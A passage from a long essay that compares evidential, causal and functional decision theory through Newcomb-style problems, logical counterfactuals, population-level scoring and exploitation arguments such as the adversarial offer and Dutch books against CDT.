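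The shared model also leaves out facts that two of the theories need, and only EDT can work from the joint probabilities alone. FDT gives different figures for the two problems even though their probabilities are the same, so it must also use the fact that the forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure and the lesion does not. CDT needs to know which variables are states and which are effects of the act, and the probabilities don't show this. The student mistook passing his exam, an effect of his act, for a state.

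### What each theory holds fixed

Yudkowsky and Soares's notation can represent the missing facts. Their agent has a model M, and for each act she modifies M to produce a "hypothetical", a picture of how things would be if she performed it. They compare hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which the agent uses to value her options and then throws away. The three theories differ only in what M contains and how the agent modifies it.

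For EDT, M is a probability distribution that the agent has updated on her observations x, and she constructs the hypothetical for an act a by conditioning on a. If W is any feature of the world, such as the contents of the box, its probability in the hypothetical is:

EDT: P(W given x and a)

This equals W's previous probability only if the act is not evidence about W. The agent holds fixed only what she has observed and what she was already certain of.

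For CDT, M also includes a causal graph, and the agent intervenes on her act. Sjölander describes an intervention as deleting the equation for a variable and putting a constant in its place in all the other equations. A simple model of the smoking lesion has four equations. Chance determines the lesion, the lesion and chance determine the act, the lesion determines the cancer, and the act and the cancer determine the agent's utility. To find out what would happen if she smoked, she deletes the equation for the act and writes "smoke" into the equation for utility. Those for the lesion and the cancer don't mention the act, so they give the same results as before. In general, writing "do" for an intervention:

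CDT: P(W given do(act = a)) = P(W), if the act does not cause W

FDT applies the same operation at a different point. Its graph has a node for the output of the agent's decision procedure, with one arrow to her act and another to the forecast. When she sets that node to "one box", the forecast changes with it, while the lesion keeps its old probability:

FDT: P(W given do(output = a)) = P(W), if W does not depend on the output

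A causal theorist could use this larger graph and still take both boxes. When she intervenes on the act, the probability that the box is full stays the same, despite the arrow from her procedure to the forecast. An evidential theorist could use the same graph and still condition on the act. So people can agree completely about what depends on what and still disagree about what to do. They must agree only if M also includes a rule about what to hold fixed when supposing an act, but anyone who has adopted such a rule has already chosen a decision theory. They then don't need Kovařík's definition, just as Dawid's patient doesn't need matching groups once she knows her two distributions.

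### Scenarios that the model rules out

The definition does exclude some comparisons if the predictor is perfect or the boxes are transparent. If M assigns zero probability to a mistaken prediction, then taking one box and finding it empty is impossible in M, and so is taking both and finding a million. CDT uses these scenarios, but EDT and FDT don't. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a causal theorist, Carl, walking away from a perfect predictor with $1,000. If someone asks what he would have got by taking one box, he will answer that he would have left with nothing, even though that would require the perfect predictor to have made a mistake.

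FDT conflicts with the other half of the definition. When the boxes are transparent and the player sees a million dollars, o includes a full box. CDT and EDT then compare $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for one. An FDT agent instead supposes that her procedure responds differently to the sight of a full box, and lets the forecast change to match. If the predictor is 90% reliable about this response, and she would take both boxes on seeing an empty one, the values are:

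One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100

Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So when she supposes that she takes both boxes, she thinks it 90% likely that she would be looking at an empty box, although she can see a full one.

This problem never arises for EDT, because conditioning on an act can't restore a possibility that M or o has excluded. The definition therefore isn't neutral when read strictly, since EDT satisfies it automatically, much as CDT satisfies the same-past rule.

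Kovařík reads the definition loosely. People reason about impossible things all the time, such as the Sun going round the Earth, and Kovařík gives three reasons why the definition can accommodate this. Most people's models are so fragmented and mistaken that an impossible supposition doesn't make them inconsistent. People can also replace their observations o with others, o′, as Kovařík does when imagining never having started to write the comment. And if M itself forbids a supposition, they can relax M. Someone who knows that May has 31 days can pretend to remember only that the number is between 28 and 31, and can then reasonably imagine a May of 30 days, but not one of 370.

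With these allowances, both CDT and FDT satisfy the definition again. Carl can relax the assumption that the predictor is perfect, and the FDT agent can replace what she has seen. But the May example doesn't show how to choose between two natural ways to relax a model. To imagine taking one box, Carl could suppose either that the forecast is wrong or that it is different, and each is a small change.

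Causal theorists face the same choice about physics. To imagine a different act in a deterministic world, they relax either the laws or the past. Gallow argued in 2023 that an interventionist theory can keep both the laws and the universe's initial conditions, according to the blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, whose author is not convinced.

Leong replies to Kovařík that convention settles part of the matter, and compares counterfactuals to numbers. People began with the counting numbers and later found it convenient to admit fractions, zero, negative numbers and finally complex numbers. Each step changed what counted as a number. The choices were matters of convention alone, but they weren't arbitrary, since some extensions are more natural than others. Similarly, counterfactuals first get their meaning from cases of real uncertainty, and people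 then extend that meaning to cases without uncertainty. Leong expects that one could list the main features that make people accept a counterfactual as valid and let each person decide how much weight to give each one.

In *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention*, Leong applies this to the wording of decision problems. If a problem describes the predictor as perfect, readers will probably assume that the forecast would be right whatever the player chose. If instead an infallible source tells the player only that the predictor will get her choice right, the forecast might have been wrong had she chosen differently. Carl's empty-handed one-boxer is impossible under the first wording but may be possible under the second.

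This explains how readers can disagree about a puzzle without noticing that they have understood it differently. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to take one box or both, because studying how people talk can't tell them what to do. Leong recognises the worry that good decisions should not depend on convention, and hints that counterfactuals, like probabilities, may lie somewhere between the subjective and the objective.

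### An agent that already knows its choice

Kovařík's allowances matter most when the agent's own choice is part of the model. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money, but it reasons about itself as one more part of the world and can therefore come to know what it will do. Suppose it is certain that it will take the $5. If A is the act of taking the $10 and B is any result, the agent can't calculate how likely B would be:

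P(B given A) = P(B and A) ÷ P(A) = 0 ÷ 0

Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT leaves out any act with a probability of zero. The agent therefore takes the $5, as it was certain it would. Kovařík's definition, read strictly, gives no reason to object, because the model contains no second scenario to compare with the first. CDT gets the right answer by replacing the equation for the agent's act with taking the $10, which shows that the agent would be $5 richer. This is clearly the right comparison, but taking the $10 is impossible in M.

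Agents that reason by proof can fail in a stranger way. Demski and Garrabrant describe such an agent with two short programs. The universe program outputs whatever number the agent program outputs, so taking 5 yields 5 and taking 10 yields 10. The agent program searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y". If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes 5, and otherwise it takes 10. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes 5.

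This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. Let P be "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0", and suppose that P has a proof:

1. The agent finds the proof and takes 5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take 10, so the second half is true as well. In logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition is true whatever comes after it.

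So a proof of P would make P true. The agent can prove this too, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove P, so it takes the 5. It turns down the 10 because it can prove the 10 would be worthless, which it can prove only because it turns down the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious, but it is logically valid, so the agent can't find a mistake by thinking longer. An agent with a different design searches proofs from shortest to longest, accepts the first one about both options, and takes whichever option is better according to that proof. It picks the 10 here but can fail in a universe that is harder to predict.

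An obvious remedy is to make the agent uncertain. One commenter on Leong's post argues that real agents never know enough about themselves or the world for the paradox to arise. Kovařík's remark about π suggests something similar, since an agent that has not calculated its choice can treat both options as possible. Demski and Garrabrant reply that uncertainty makes the counterfactual well defined but not necessarily reasonable. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the same proof, conditional on facing it. Kovařík treats how to update a model on new logical information as a separate problem. For this agent the two problems are hard to separate, because it deliberates by drawing logical conclusions about its own choice.

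Demski and Garrabrant also consider the idea that counterfactuals are subjective and agents invent them, which is close to Kovařík's starting point. They think the puzzle remains, because intelligent agents do something when they make decisions, and nobody has explained what. People take the $10 even if they have absurd ideas about the alternative, such as that they would have to be blind to take the $5.

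*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Leong 2019) proposes that an agent choosing between $5 and $10 should forget everything it knows about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Its expected winnings are then 5p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is zero. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent also forgets that it saw the million. It can then compare a one-boxer who finds the box full with a two-boxer who finds it empty, and the one-boxer gets more money.

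The information to erase is obvious in the five-and-ten problem but not in the transparent problem. Leong erases the contents of the box and keeps the predictor's accuracy. A causal theorist could erase the accuracy and keep the contents, and would also get two consistent scenarios. Leong thinks this would be a mistake because a different choice has to come with a different forecast, but the causal theorist denies this. By the time of the exchange with Kovařík, Leong had moved away from erasure, because people don't construct counterfactuals only by removing information, and closer to Kovařík's idea of replacing o with o′.

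### Supposing that a program does what it can't do

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, look for an account that doesn't depend on what the agent knows. They consider a deterministic program in a deterministic environment, where only one action will ever occur, and ask what "would happen" if the program acted otherwise. Decision theories, they say, formalise this question differently. EDT gives no answer for actions with a probability of zero. CDT gives one only after somebody has drawn a graph in which the action is a single node, but a sufficiently accurate description of a computer would represent the action as arising from many transistors. Treating it as a single node may also leave out something important, such as the possibility that some choices need more computation than others and could make the machine overheat.

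To answer the question with a logical counterfactual, we suppose that the program's output is different, which is like supposing that a sum has a different answer. Some such suppositions seem to have clear consequences. For example, if P equalled NP, the encryption that protects the internet would fail. P equalling NP roughly means that any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The claim about encryption would still seem sensible if someone proved that P and NP differ. But in standard logic anything follows from a falsehood, so it would then be equally valid to say that the encryption would survive.

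Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, test two approaches. One uses a graph with a node for the output of the agent's algorithm, as FDT does. To draw this graph, the agent must recognise its own algorithm elsewhere, even when another machine runs it in a different programming language. It must also know how a change in its output would affect algorithms that aren't copies of its own, such as one that relies on an imperfect model of the agent. Nobody has a general method for either task.

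The other approach replaces the graph with a search for proofs. The procedure goes through the outcomes from best to worst, looking for an action that provably leads to each one. Soares and Fallenstein try it on a game between two identical programs that can each cooperate or defect. A program gets 3 if it alone defects, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if it alone cooperates. The procedure finds no proof that either action leads to 3, because the programs always do the same thing. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates.

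The method is less reliable for analysing other programs. Suppose a program can pick High, Medium or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and always picks Low. We can prove that it never picks Medium, so we can also prove "if it picks Medium, it gets 3". If the procedure checks Medium before High, it will identify Medium as the program's best option. Soares and Fallenstein explain that this can't happen when the procedure analyses itself. But they doubt that reasoning about logical implications is the right approach, and they leave open whether a satisfactory general method exists.

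Model-relative comparability doesn't help find one. Someone who has worked out that the program always picks Low knows that it can't pick High or Medium. She still needs to say that High would yield 3 and Medium would yield 2, and the definition can't distinguish these statements from the spurious one.

### Leong's circle

Leong came to think that counterfactuals can be explained only in terms of counterfactuals. *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, a later post by Leong, asks why agents don't construct crazy counterfactuals, such as that the world would explode if somebody published a blog post. Presumably agents who did so would do worse. But giving that answer involves imagining agents with different habits and comparing how they would do in various possible worlds.

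It then matters which worlds count as possible. An agent might consider only a world like ours and one with unicorns and fountains of gold. Anyone who objects that this agent would make poor decisions is again judging its performance across the worlds she herself considers possible. An agent that starts with a set W of possible worlds will reaffirm W. It will conclude that agents who use W decide well and that those who use a different set decide badly, except in the rare cases where the difference doesn't matter.

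Leong accepts the circularity, because the alternative may be to stop at a point with no justification, and allows that evidence can revise the starting assumptions. Lewis's theory doesn't clearly avoid the circularity, because he chose his standards of similarity to fit counterfactuals that people already accepted. Kovařík's definition is circular because it uses the word "possible". A person has to decide what M should contain before she can ask what is possible in M, and if Leong is right, she will decide by imagining how useful different models would be to her.

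The LessWrong user tailcalled tries to break part of the circle in *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*. Tailcalled holds that causation is real, but that people make up counterfactuals by altering a causal description of the world. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and the ones that reason causally reproduce more and become more common. One can state this as a fact about what happened, without imagining alternatives. Tailcalled admits that the circularity may return if one adds that these organisms spread because they reason causally.

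This is a plausible account of why people are good at imagining the consequences of what they do. It is less useful for Newcomb's problem. Tailcalled argues that someone choosing the code for an AI should, under some idealised assumptions, choose code that follows CDT. One assumption is that the code affects the world only through its outputs. Tailcalled accepts that if others can read the code, the AI may face problems like Newcomb's, in which CDT fails.

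### Choosing what goes into a model

A demand for comparability could still help a modeler build a model, even if it has no use once the model is complete. At the least, she could require the model to leave open every option the agent is choosing between. That excludes the model of an agent that is certain to take the $5, and followers of all three theories could agree to it. But it would still allow the comparison in the cosmic-ray case between a healthy agent who takes $1 and an injured one who takes $100. To exclude that comparison, she needs the medical notion of comparability, which requires the people who take the $100 and the people who take the $1 to be equally healthy.

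Demski and Garrabrant discuss a method called epsilon-exploration that would supply such data. The agent takes each action with at least some small probability, and it must not be able to tell when it is about to experiment. This resembles randomisation in a trial. An agent that occasionally picks up the $10 bill at random will learn that doing so gets it $10.

However, random acts can have different consequences from habitual ones. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might not foresee a single random theft, or might see no point in punishing it, but would not hire an applicant who was disposed to steal. An applicant who learned about theft only from random experiments would therefore overestimate the gains from stealing.

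The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a player meets the predictor many times, and the predictor forecasts her habits with 90% accuracy but can't foresee her experiments. Her average winnings are the four figures that Erica and Chloe paired differently. If she compares her experiments with ordinary games from the same period, taking both boxes is always $1,000 better. If she compares ordinary games from before and after a change of habit, taking one box is $799,000 better. Neither comparison involves a damaged brain or an option that her model excludes. To decide which comparison shows what would happen if she took one box today, she has to know whether to imagine a single departure from her habit or a different habit, and she can't learn that from a general demand for comparable scenarios.

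## Other criteria for choosing a decision theory

If we can't choose between decision theories by requiring comparable scenarios, perhaps we can choose by the theories' results. Attempts to judge theories by what their followers earn were problematic because the predictor treats followers of different theories differently. Sjölander instead takes a single population and asks how it would fare under each theory.

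### One population, several theories

Sjölander takes the viewpoint of a policy-maker who can influence how people decide, perhaps through education, and wants them to be as well off as possible on average. In the model, each person's background factors, such as inherited genes, are random, and a system of equations determines everything else about her from them. The variable D is the decision theory she follows, and M is her own picture of how the population works. Under EDT, she picks the act whose performers do best on average, according to M. Under CDT, she picks the act that, according to M, would give the best average if everybody performed it.

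The score of a theory d is E(U(d)), the average utility people would have if the policy-maker set D to d for all of them. The policy-maker intervenes on the theory rather than the act. The background factors stay the same, so the same people live under each theory.

In the smoking lesion problem, with the numbers used earlier, half the population carries the lesion whichever theory people follow. If they all follow CDT, they all smoke and average $501,000. If they all follow EDT, they all abstain and average $500,000.

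Sjölander proves that CDT never scores lower than EDT if the followers of each theory have correct beliefs about the averages it uses, and if a theory affects people's utility only through their acts. The second assumption would fail if, say, CDT made people so introspective that they became unhappy. The averages describe the whole population, so people who follow the same theory and have the averages right must all choose the same act. CDT selects the act with the best average when everyone performs it, so no theory that makes everyone act alike can do better.

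The assumption about beliefs is stranger for EDT than for CDT. EDT uses the average utility of people who smoke, but if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so there would be no such average to have correct beliefs about. Sjölander admits to a "touch of circularity" but answers that an agent's beliefs exist before she acts and help cause her action.

A theory that recommends different acts to different people can do better than CDT. Sjölander proposes personal decision theory, under which each agent maximises her own utility and ignores the population's average. If smoking suits 60% of people and abstaining suits the other 40%, everyone smokes under CDT, which suits only 60%, while personal decision theory suits everyone. But it does so only if each person meets the demanding condition of knowing how both acts would turn out for her.

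In Newcomb's problem the second assumption can fail. The predictor might detect which theory a player follows, from her eye movements or neural activity for example, and fill the box accordingly. The theory then affects her winnings by a route that bypasses her act. If x is the small sum and z the large one, the score of a theory is:

E(U(d)) = x × P(people take both boxes under d) + z × (1 − P(the predictor expects both under d))

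Everyone takes both boxes under CDT, and everyone takes one under EDT if the predictor is accurate enough. Suppose moving everyone from EDT to CDT raises the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing by Δ. The move gains x from the transparent box and loses zΔ from the opaque one, so CDT scores higher only if Δ is less than x/z. With x = $1,000 and z = $1,000,000, that threshold is 0.001.

| What the predictor examines | Δ | Boxes full under EDT / CDT | Average under EDT | Average under CDT |
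|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of the player's theory | 0.8 | 90% / 10% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Only her schooling | 0 | 50% / 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |

EDT leads by $799,000 in the first case, and CDT leads by $1,000 in the second. A record of 90% accuracy does not show which case we are in. For example, schooling could influence both the theory people adopt and the predictor's forecasts. The predictor would then be right about most people as they are now, but its forecasts would stay the same if the policy-maker changed everyone's theory. To measure Δ, she would have to assign theories to people at random before the predictor examined them. The groups would then be comparable in the way that groups in a medical trial are, with theories assigned instead of acts.

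Theories that tell people to randomise can sometimes do slightly better than theories that tell them always to take one box or always to take both. Suppose that when people take both boxes with probability p, the predictor expects this with probability p², so it tends to miss a small inclination to take both. Their average payoff is then 1,000p + 1,000,000 × (1 − p²) dollars. This is highest when p is 0.0005, where it is 25 cents more than the payoff from always taking one box.

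### Whose choice does the score evaluate?

A two-boxer can accept all these figures. The policy-maker acts before the predictor does, so her reform resembles the early promise to take one box, which causal theorists would gladly make. E(U(d)) is CDT's own formula applied to the act of assigning a theory. A policy-maker who followed CDT and expected an effect of 0.8 would have everyone taught EDT. One who followed EDT might instead compare how well people who already follow each theory do. She could then favour EDT even when the predictor looks only at schooling, because most people who follow EDT would have full boxes.

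Timing matters too, because if the policy-maker arrived after the predictor had filled the boxes, Δ would be zero however good the predictor was, and CDT would win by $1,000. A player facing the boxes also chooses after they have been filled. The score therefore measures dispositions, and like the early promise, it can show that a disposition is good without showing that the resulting choice is good.

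*On Functional Decision Theory* similarly distinguishes an engineer, who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime, from the agent who has to choose. Schwarz adds that the engineer could change what the agent wants instead of how it decides. In a prisoner's dilemma between twins, confessing shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever her twin does, but both serve longer if both confess than if neither does. A follower of CDT who cares as much about her twin's sentence as her own will stay silent. Similarly, a follower of CDT with a strong sense of pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Schwarz would build such agents for a world like ours, where Newcomb's problem hardly ever arises.

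### Problems that reward a decision however the agent reaches it

Defenders of timeless and functional decision theory also judge theories by results, but only on a restricted class of problems. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the idea behind the restriction. If a powerful being rewarded people for having a certain gene, their wealth would not be evidence that they were rational. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice it expects, so players can reason however they like, and Yudkowsky thinks they should reason in whatever way wins.

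Yudkowsky supports this with the principle that a rational agent may envy someone's genes but never her "mere choices", because the agent could make the same choices. The principle is a reply to a dialogue by James Joyce, in which Irene refuses $1,000 and is rich, while Rachel takes it and is not. Rachel admits that she wishes she were the type who refuses, but says that she is wishing for Irene's options, not approving of Irene's choice. Yudkowsky's advice to Rachel is to do the act she envies.

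Rachel can answer with the opportunity defence, since refusing the money now would not change the psychologist's forecast about her. The principle about envy applies only after she and Yudkowsky have settled whether Irene is rich because of her choice or because of her circumstances.

Yudkowsky and Soares later built this idea into their definition of a fair problem, which also requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate. Besides Schwarz's doubts about what it means for the outcome to "depend" only on the agent's behaviour, the definition faces a difficulty that Yudkowsky and Soares point out themselves. Suppose someone makes a copy of an agent who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what people do, but the original always suffers it, while a follower of CDT may escape. Yudkowsky and Soares would instead compare the original with a follower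 of CDT who has to act differently from his own copy to avoid punishment. That seems right, but they can't say in general how to translate a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent one for another. They therefore need a prior judgement of fairness to apply a restriction that was supposed to determine which comparisons are fair.

MacAskill (2019) objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that success on a class of problems nobody can define is weak evidence. Like Schwarz, he thinks citing the classic cases begs the question, because each side has its own account of expected utility.

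MacAskill finds several standards behind the claim that FDT gets the most utility. The most common is how well agents would fare over their lives if they used the theory. That is a standard for judging decision procedures, whereas CDT and EDT are meant to be criteria for which acts are right. In chess, the standard of success is checkmate, but a player who thinks about nothing else will do worse than one who follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, the best decision procedure for a person need not mention what makes an act right. It is unlikely to be CDT, EDT or FDT, since no human brain could carry out their calculations from moment to moment.

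The best procedure also depends on the world. MacAskill says that, as a parent, he would hope his child follows EDT if she might carry a gene that causes cancer, but CDT if he knew that she did not carry it. In the first case, he treats the child's theory as evidence about her genes. A parent who could choose the theory would be in the position of Sjölander's policy-maker. Teaching the child EDT would deprive her of the pleasure of smoking without changing her genes.

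His own proposal is to apply CDT to everything, including acts, characters and rules, and to let the verdicts differ. It can be right to become a person who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas and also right to defect in a particular one. When such a person cooperates, she acts irrationally because of a disposition that it was rational to acquire. This proposal fits Sjölander's results well, but it will not satisfy Yudkowsky, who thinks a theory is mistaken if it counts the disposition as rational and the act as irrational.

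### Bombs, Scots and calculators

MacAskill also doubts that the class of fair problems includes most versions of Newcomb's problem. The predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. This method doesn't involve anything like running the player's decision procedure, so on the most natural reading FDT recommends two-boxing. A Scot who takes both boxes will probably find a million dollars anyway. Whether she gets the million depends on her nationality and not on her decision, so a defender of FDT could call the problem unfair. The case would then not count against FDT, but the same reasoning would exclude many of the Newcomb problems on which EDT and CDT disagree.

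The boundary of the class is also hard to find. If a physical process makes people take one box and also puts money in it, without any predictor, FDT treats the case like the smoking lesion and recommends taking both boxes. If someone instead observes the process, works out what the player will do and adds the money herself, FDT presumably recommends taking one. MacAskill describes a series of cases in between, with observers who understand less and less of what they are doing. Somewhere in the series, a tiny physical change must reverse FDT's recommendation, which he finds implausible.

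He suspects that there is often no fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours shows one. Whether the two machines compute the same thing depends on how people there read the sign. They do if it marks positive numbers, but not if it marks negative ones, as ours does. A defender of FDT would need an account of computation that limits such reinterpretation before she could say what depends on an agent's decision.

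MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases simulated her long ago, and would have put the bomb in Left only if it expected her to take Right. It left a note saying that it expected her to take Right. Nobody else is alive, so her choice can't affect her reputation. Under FDT, she should take Left, because if her procedure selected Left, there would almost certainly be no bomb. MacAskill thinks that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the better one.

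Demski replied in a comment on MacAskill's post that we should judge policies by the probabilities that held before the predictor acted. By that standard, someone disposed to take Left has a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning, while someone disposed to take Right is certain to pay $100. So Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion.

MacAskill answered an earlier version of this reply with an example. A diner used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. Her old probabilities favour avocado, but she should obviously order hummus. Demski answers that her old probabilities favour the policy of tasting both and then ordering whichever she likes. That seems correct, so the example doesn't count against judging policies in advance. In Bomb, however, the best policy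 requires an act that the agent can see will kill her.

Demski holds that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, because a theory's performance is its average over everyone who goes through that process. This gives "the most utility" a definite meaning, but the average includes everyone the predictor examined, almost none of whom see a bomb, while MacAskill counts only the person who is looking at one. Choosing between these two ways of counting is the same as choosing which players to group together when the boxes are transparent.

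### A seller who profits from causal theorists

An argument from exploitation seems to avoid these disputes about whom to compare. Oesterheld and Conitzer look for a case in which a follower of CDT gives away money he could have kept, rather than one in which followers of CDT merely earn less than somebody else.

In their adversarial offer, a buyer may purchase one of two boxes for $1, or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and the buyer has no coin or other random device that she could not foresee. Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing the money, so his average result is:

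0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT therefore tells him to buy nothing. CDT uses his probabilities before he takes his own choice into account. Let p1 and p2 be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy the first box and the second box, and p0 his probability that she expected him to buy neither. The first box contains money with probability p0 + p2 and the second with probability p0 + p1. These add up to 1 + p0, so at least one of them is 50% or more. For that box:

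U(buy) ≥ 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

CDT therefore tells him to buy a box, and the seller makes 25 cents on average.

This argument compares what the buyer gets if he accepts the offer with what he would get if he declined, not with what a luckier customer gets. If he declines, he keeps his money whatever the seller predicted and whatever the boxes contain. The two-boxer's complaint that others had better opportunities therefore does not apply.

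A causal theorist can still dispute the loss, because the figure of −$0.25 uses probabilities conditional on the purchase. She would have to say that the box was a good buy when the buyer bought it, even though he agrees with the seller, as soon as he has paid, that it is probably empty. Because the meaning of "expected" is contested here, Oesterheld and Conitzer add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday. On Monday she offers not to present the boxes on Tuesday if the buyer pays her $0.20. He knows that otherwise he will buy a box, and on Monday he treats this purchase like any other future event, so he expects it to cost him $0.25. CDT therefore tells him to pay the $0.20, although he would have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

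This is very similar to Newcomb Coin Toss, where a follower of EDT pays a fee to prevent her own later choice. Anyone who counts that fee against EDT should also count this one against CDT. Followers of EDT can be exploited too, since they pay $1,000 in response to the termite letter.

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that a decision theory's advice may change over time for good reasons. CDT favours promising early on to take one box but later recommends taking both, because by then the player can no longer influence the contents. When the boxes are transparent, EDT's advice changes similarly once the player sees what is in them. Between Monday and Tuesday, however, the buyer learns nothing and loses no influence over anything. His view changes only because Tuesday's choice has become his present one.

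### How causal theorists reply to the seller

One reply is that a rational buyer would be unpredictable. But he would have to be completely unpredictable, because the seller needs only a slight edge. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in each box she fills and make an average of 5.5 cents a sale, while CDT still advises buying. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a computer program whose code the seller can read, she can predict its choice. If the buyer has a fair coin, the seller can threaten to empty the boxes if she sees him toss it. Even CDT then advises against tossing it, and the buyer goes back to choosing a box directly.

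Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, argues that a causal theorist should choose an option only if it looks best when he knows he is about to take it, rather than rely on the probabilities he had before deliberating. Buying either box fails this test, because once the buyer is about to buy one, the other looks better. Declining fails too, since a buyer who expects to decline should think that both boxes are full. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday.

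If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz thinks that declining is intuitively better than buying, but he allows that there may be no norm of rationality that applies here. CDT then doesn't recommend the purchase, but it also gives no guidance to a buyer who could easily keep his dollar.

Another reply involves attitudes to risk. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) considers closely related cases by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, in which playing safe seems rational. CDT recommends the risky option there only if the agent is neutral about risk. By the same reasoning, a cautious buyer could decline the adversarial offer. But he would have to be extremely cautious if the seller were more accurate. A seller who is right 99% of the time could put $90 in each box and still make 10 cents a sale on average. By causal reasoning, the buyer would see at least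 an even chance of gaining $89 against a risk of losing $1.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a repair to CDT that keeps two-boxing. The buyer could consider a range of probability assignments instead of one, and judge each option by the assignment that is worst for it. Each box is probably empty under some assignment, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is $1,000 better under every assignment, so someone using this rule still takes both boxes. The adversarial offer is therefore strong evidence against the usual form of CDT but much weaker evidence against two-boxing.

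Disputes about fairness can arise again in other cases of exploitation. Schwarz discusses a case from Gallow in which a player takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. The predictor leaves nothing in the box it expects her to end up with, $100 in the one after that, and a debt of $100 in the third. If the prediction is correct, the next box is always $100 better than the one she holds, so CDT tells her to swap. She ends up $60 poorer, while a follower of EDT keeps her first box and breaks even.

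Schwarz replies that the set-up disfavours followers of CDT. The first box a follower of CDT takes contains a debt of $100, because the predictor expected her to swap it, while the first box a follower of EDT takes is empty. If the follower of CDT had kept her box, she would have lost $100 instead of $60. This is the opportunity defence again, and it works here because the value of keeping the box depends on the prediction, whereas declining the adversarial offer is worth the same whatever the seller predicted.

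### Bets before and during a choice

The buyer's regret shows that a follower of CDT values a box differently when choosing it than afterwards. Demski, in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, bases a general argument on such differences. One example uses the traveller whose choice of city Death has foreseen. He thinks he is equally likely to choose either city, so by causal reasoning each gives him a 50% chance of survival. As he chooses, he can also buy a bet that costs 1 unit and pays 3 if he survives. The bet seems to gain him 0.5 units on average, so he buys it. Once he has chosen, he is sure that Death is waiting for him, so he accepts 0.5 units in return for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. The two payments of 3 cancel out, so he ends up 0.5 units poorer whether or not he survives.

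He may foresee all this, but refusing the first bet would not help. He knows he will take the second bet, which the bookmaker offers in any case.

In reply to a commenter, Demski also describes a version in which the bookmaker reverses the order. Suppose a Newcomb player thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. Before she chooses, the bookmaker sells her a ticket for $20. If she takes one box, the ticket pays her $500 if the box is full and costs her $500 if it is empty. If she takes both, it is void. One-boxers find a full box 90% of the time, so the ticket is worth $400 to her if she takes one box, and $200 overall. While she is choosing, the bookmaker offers her $10 to issue an identical ticket to him. By causal reasoning, the box is as likely to be full as empty whatever she does, so she expects to lose nothing on average by issuing the ticket. She accepts, the two tickets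 cancel, and she has lost $10.

Only someone whose causal and evidential expectations differ can lose money in this way. Demski concludes that the two should agree under any method of constructing counterfactuals, including those that allow for logical dependence. A follower of FDT would therefore lose $10 on the same ticket in the smoking lesion problem, if it paid out when she abstained and had no lesion. Before choosing, she would think that 90% of abstainers are free of the lesion, but while choosing she would give herself a 50% chance of being free of it. She could avoid the loss by adopting EDT's figures, or by learning enough about her own cravings for the tickle defence to apply.

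Demski acknowledges that the argument is limited, because a committed two-boxer can ignore the bookmaker. If she thinks there is only a 1% chance that she will take one box, the ticket is worth just $4 to her, and if she is certain that she will take both, it is worth nothing. She and the evidential theorist agree that two-boxing is worth $101,000 to someone who is sure to do it, and they differ only about an act that she will not perform. A commenter also doubted that the method works in every case, because a bet on an act may make that act more attractive and so change what it is evidence of. Demski's answer is to keep the bets tiny.

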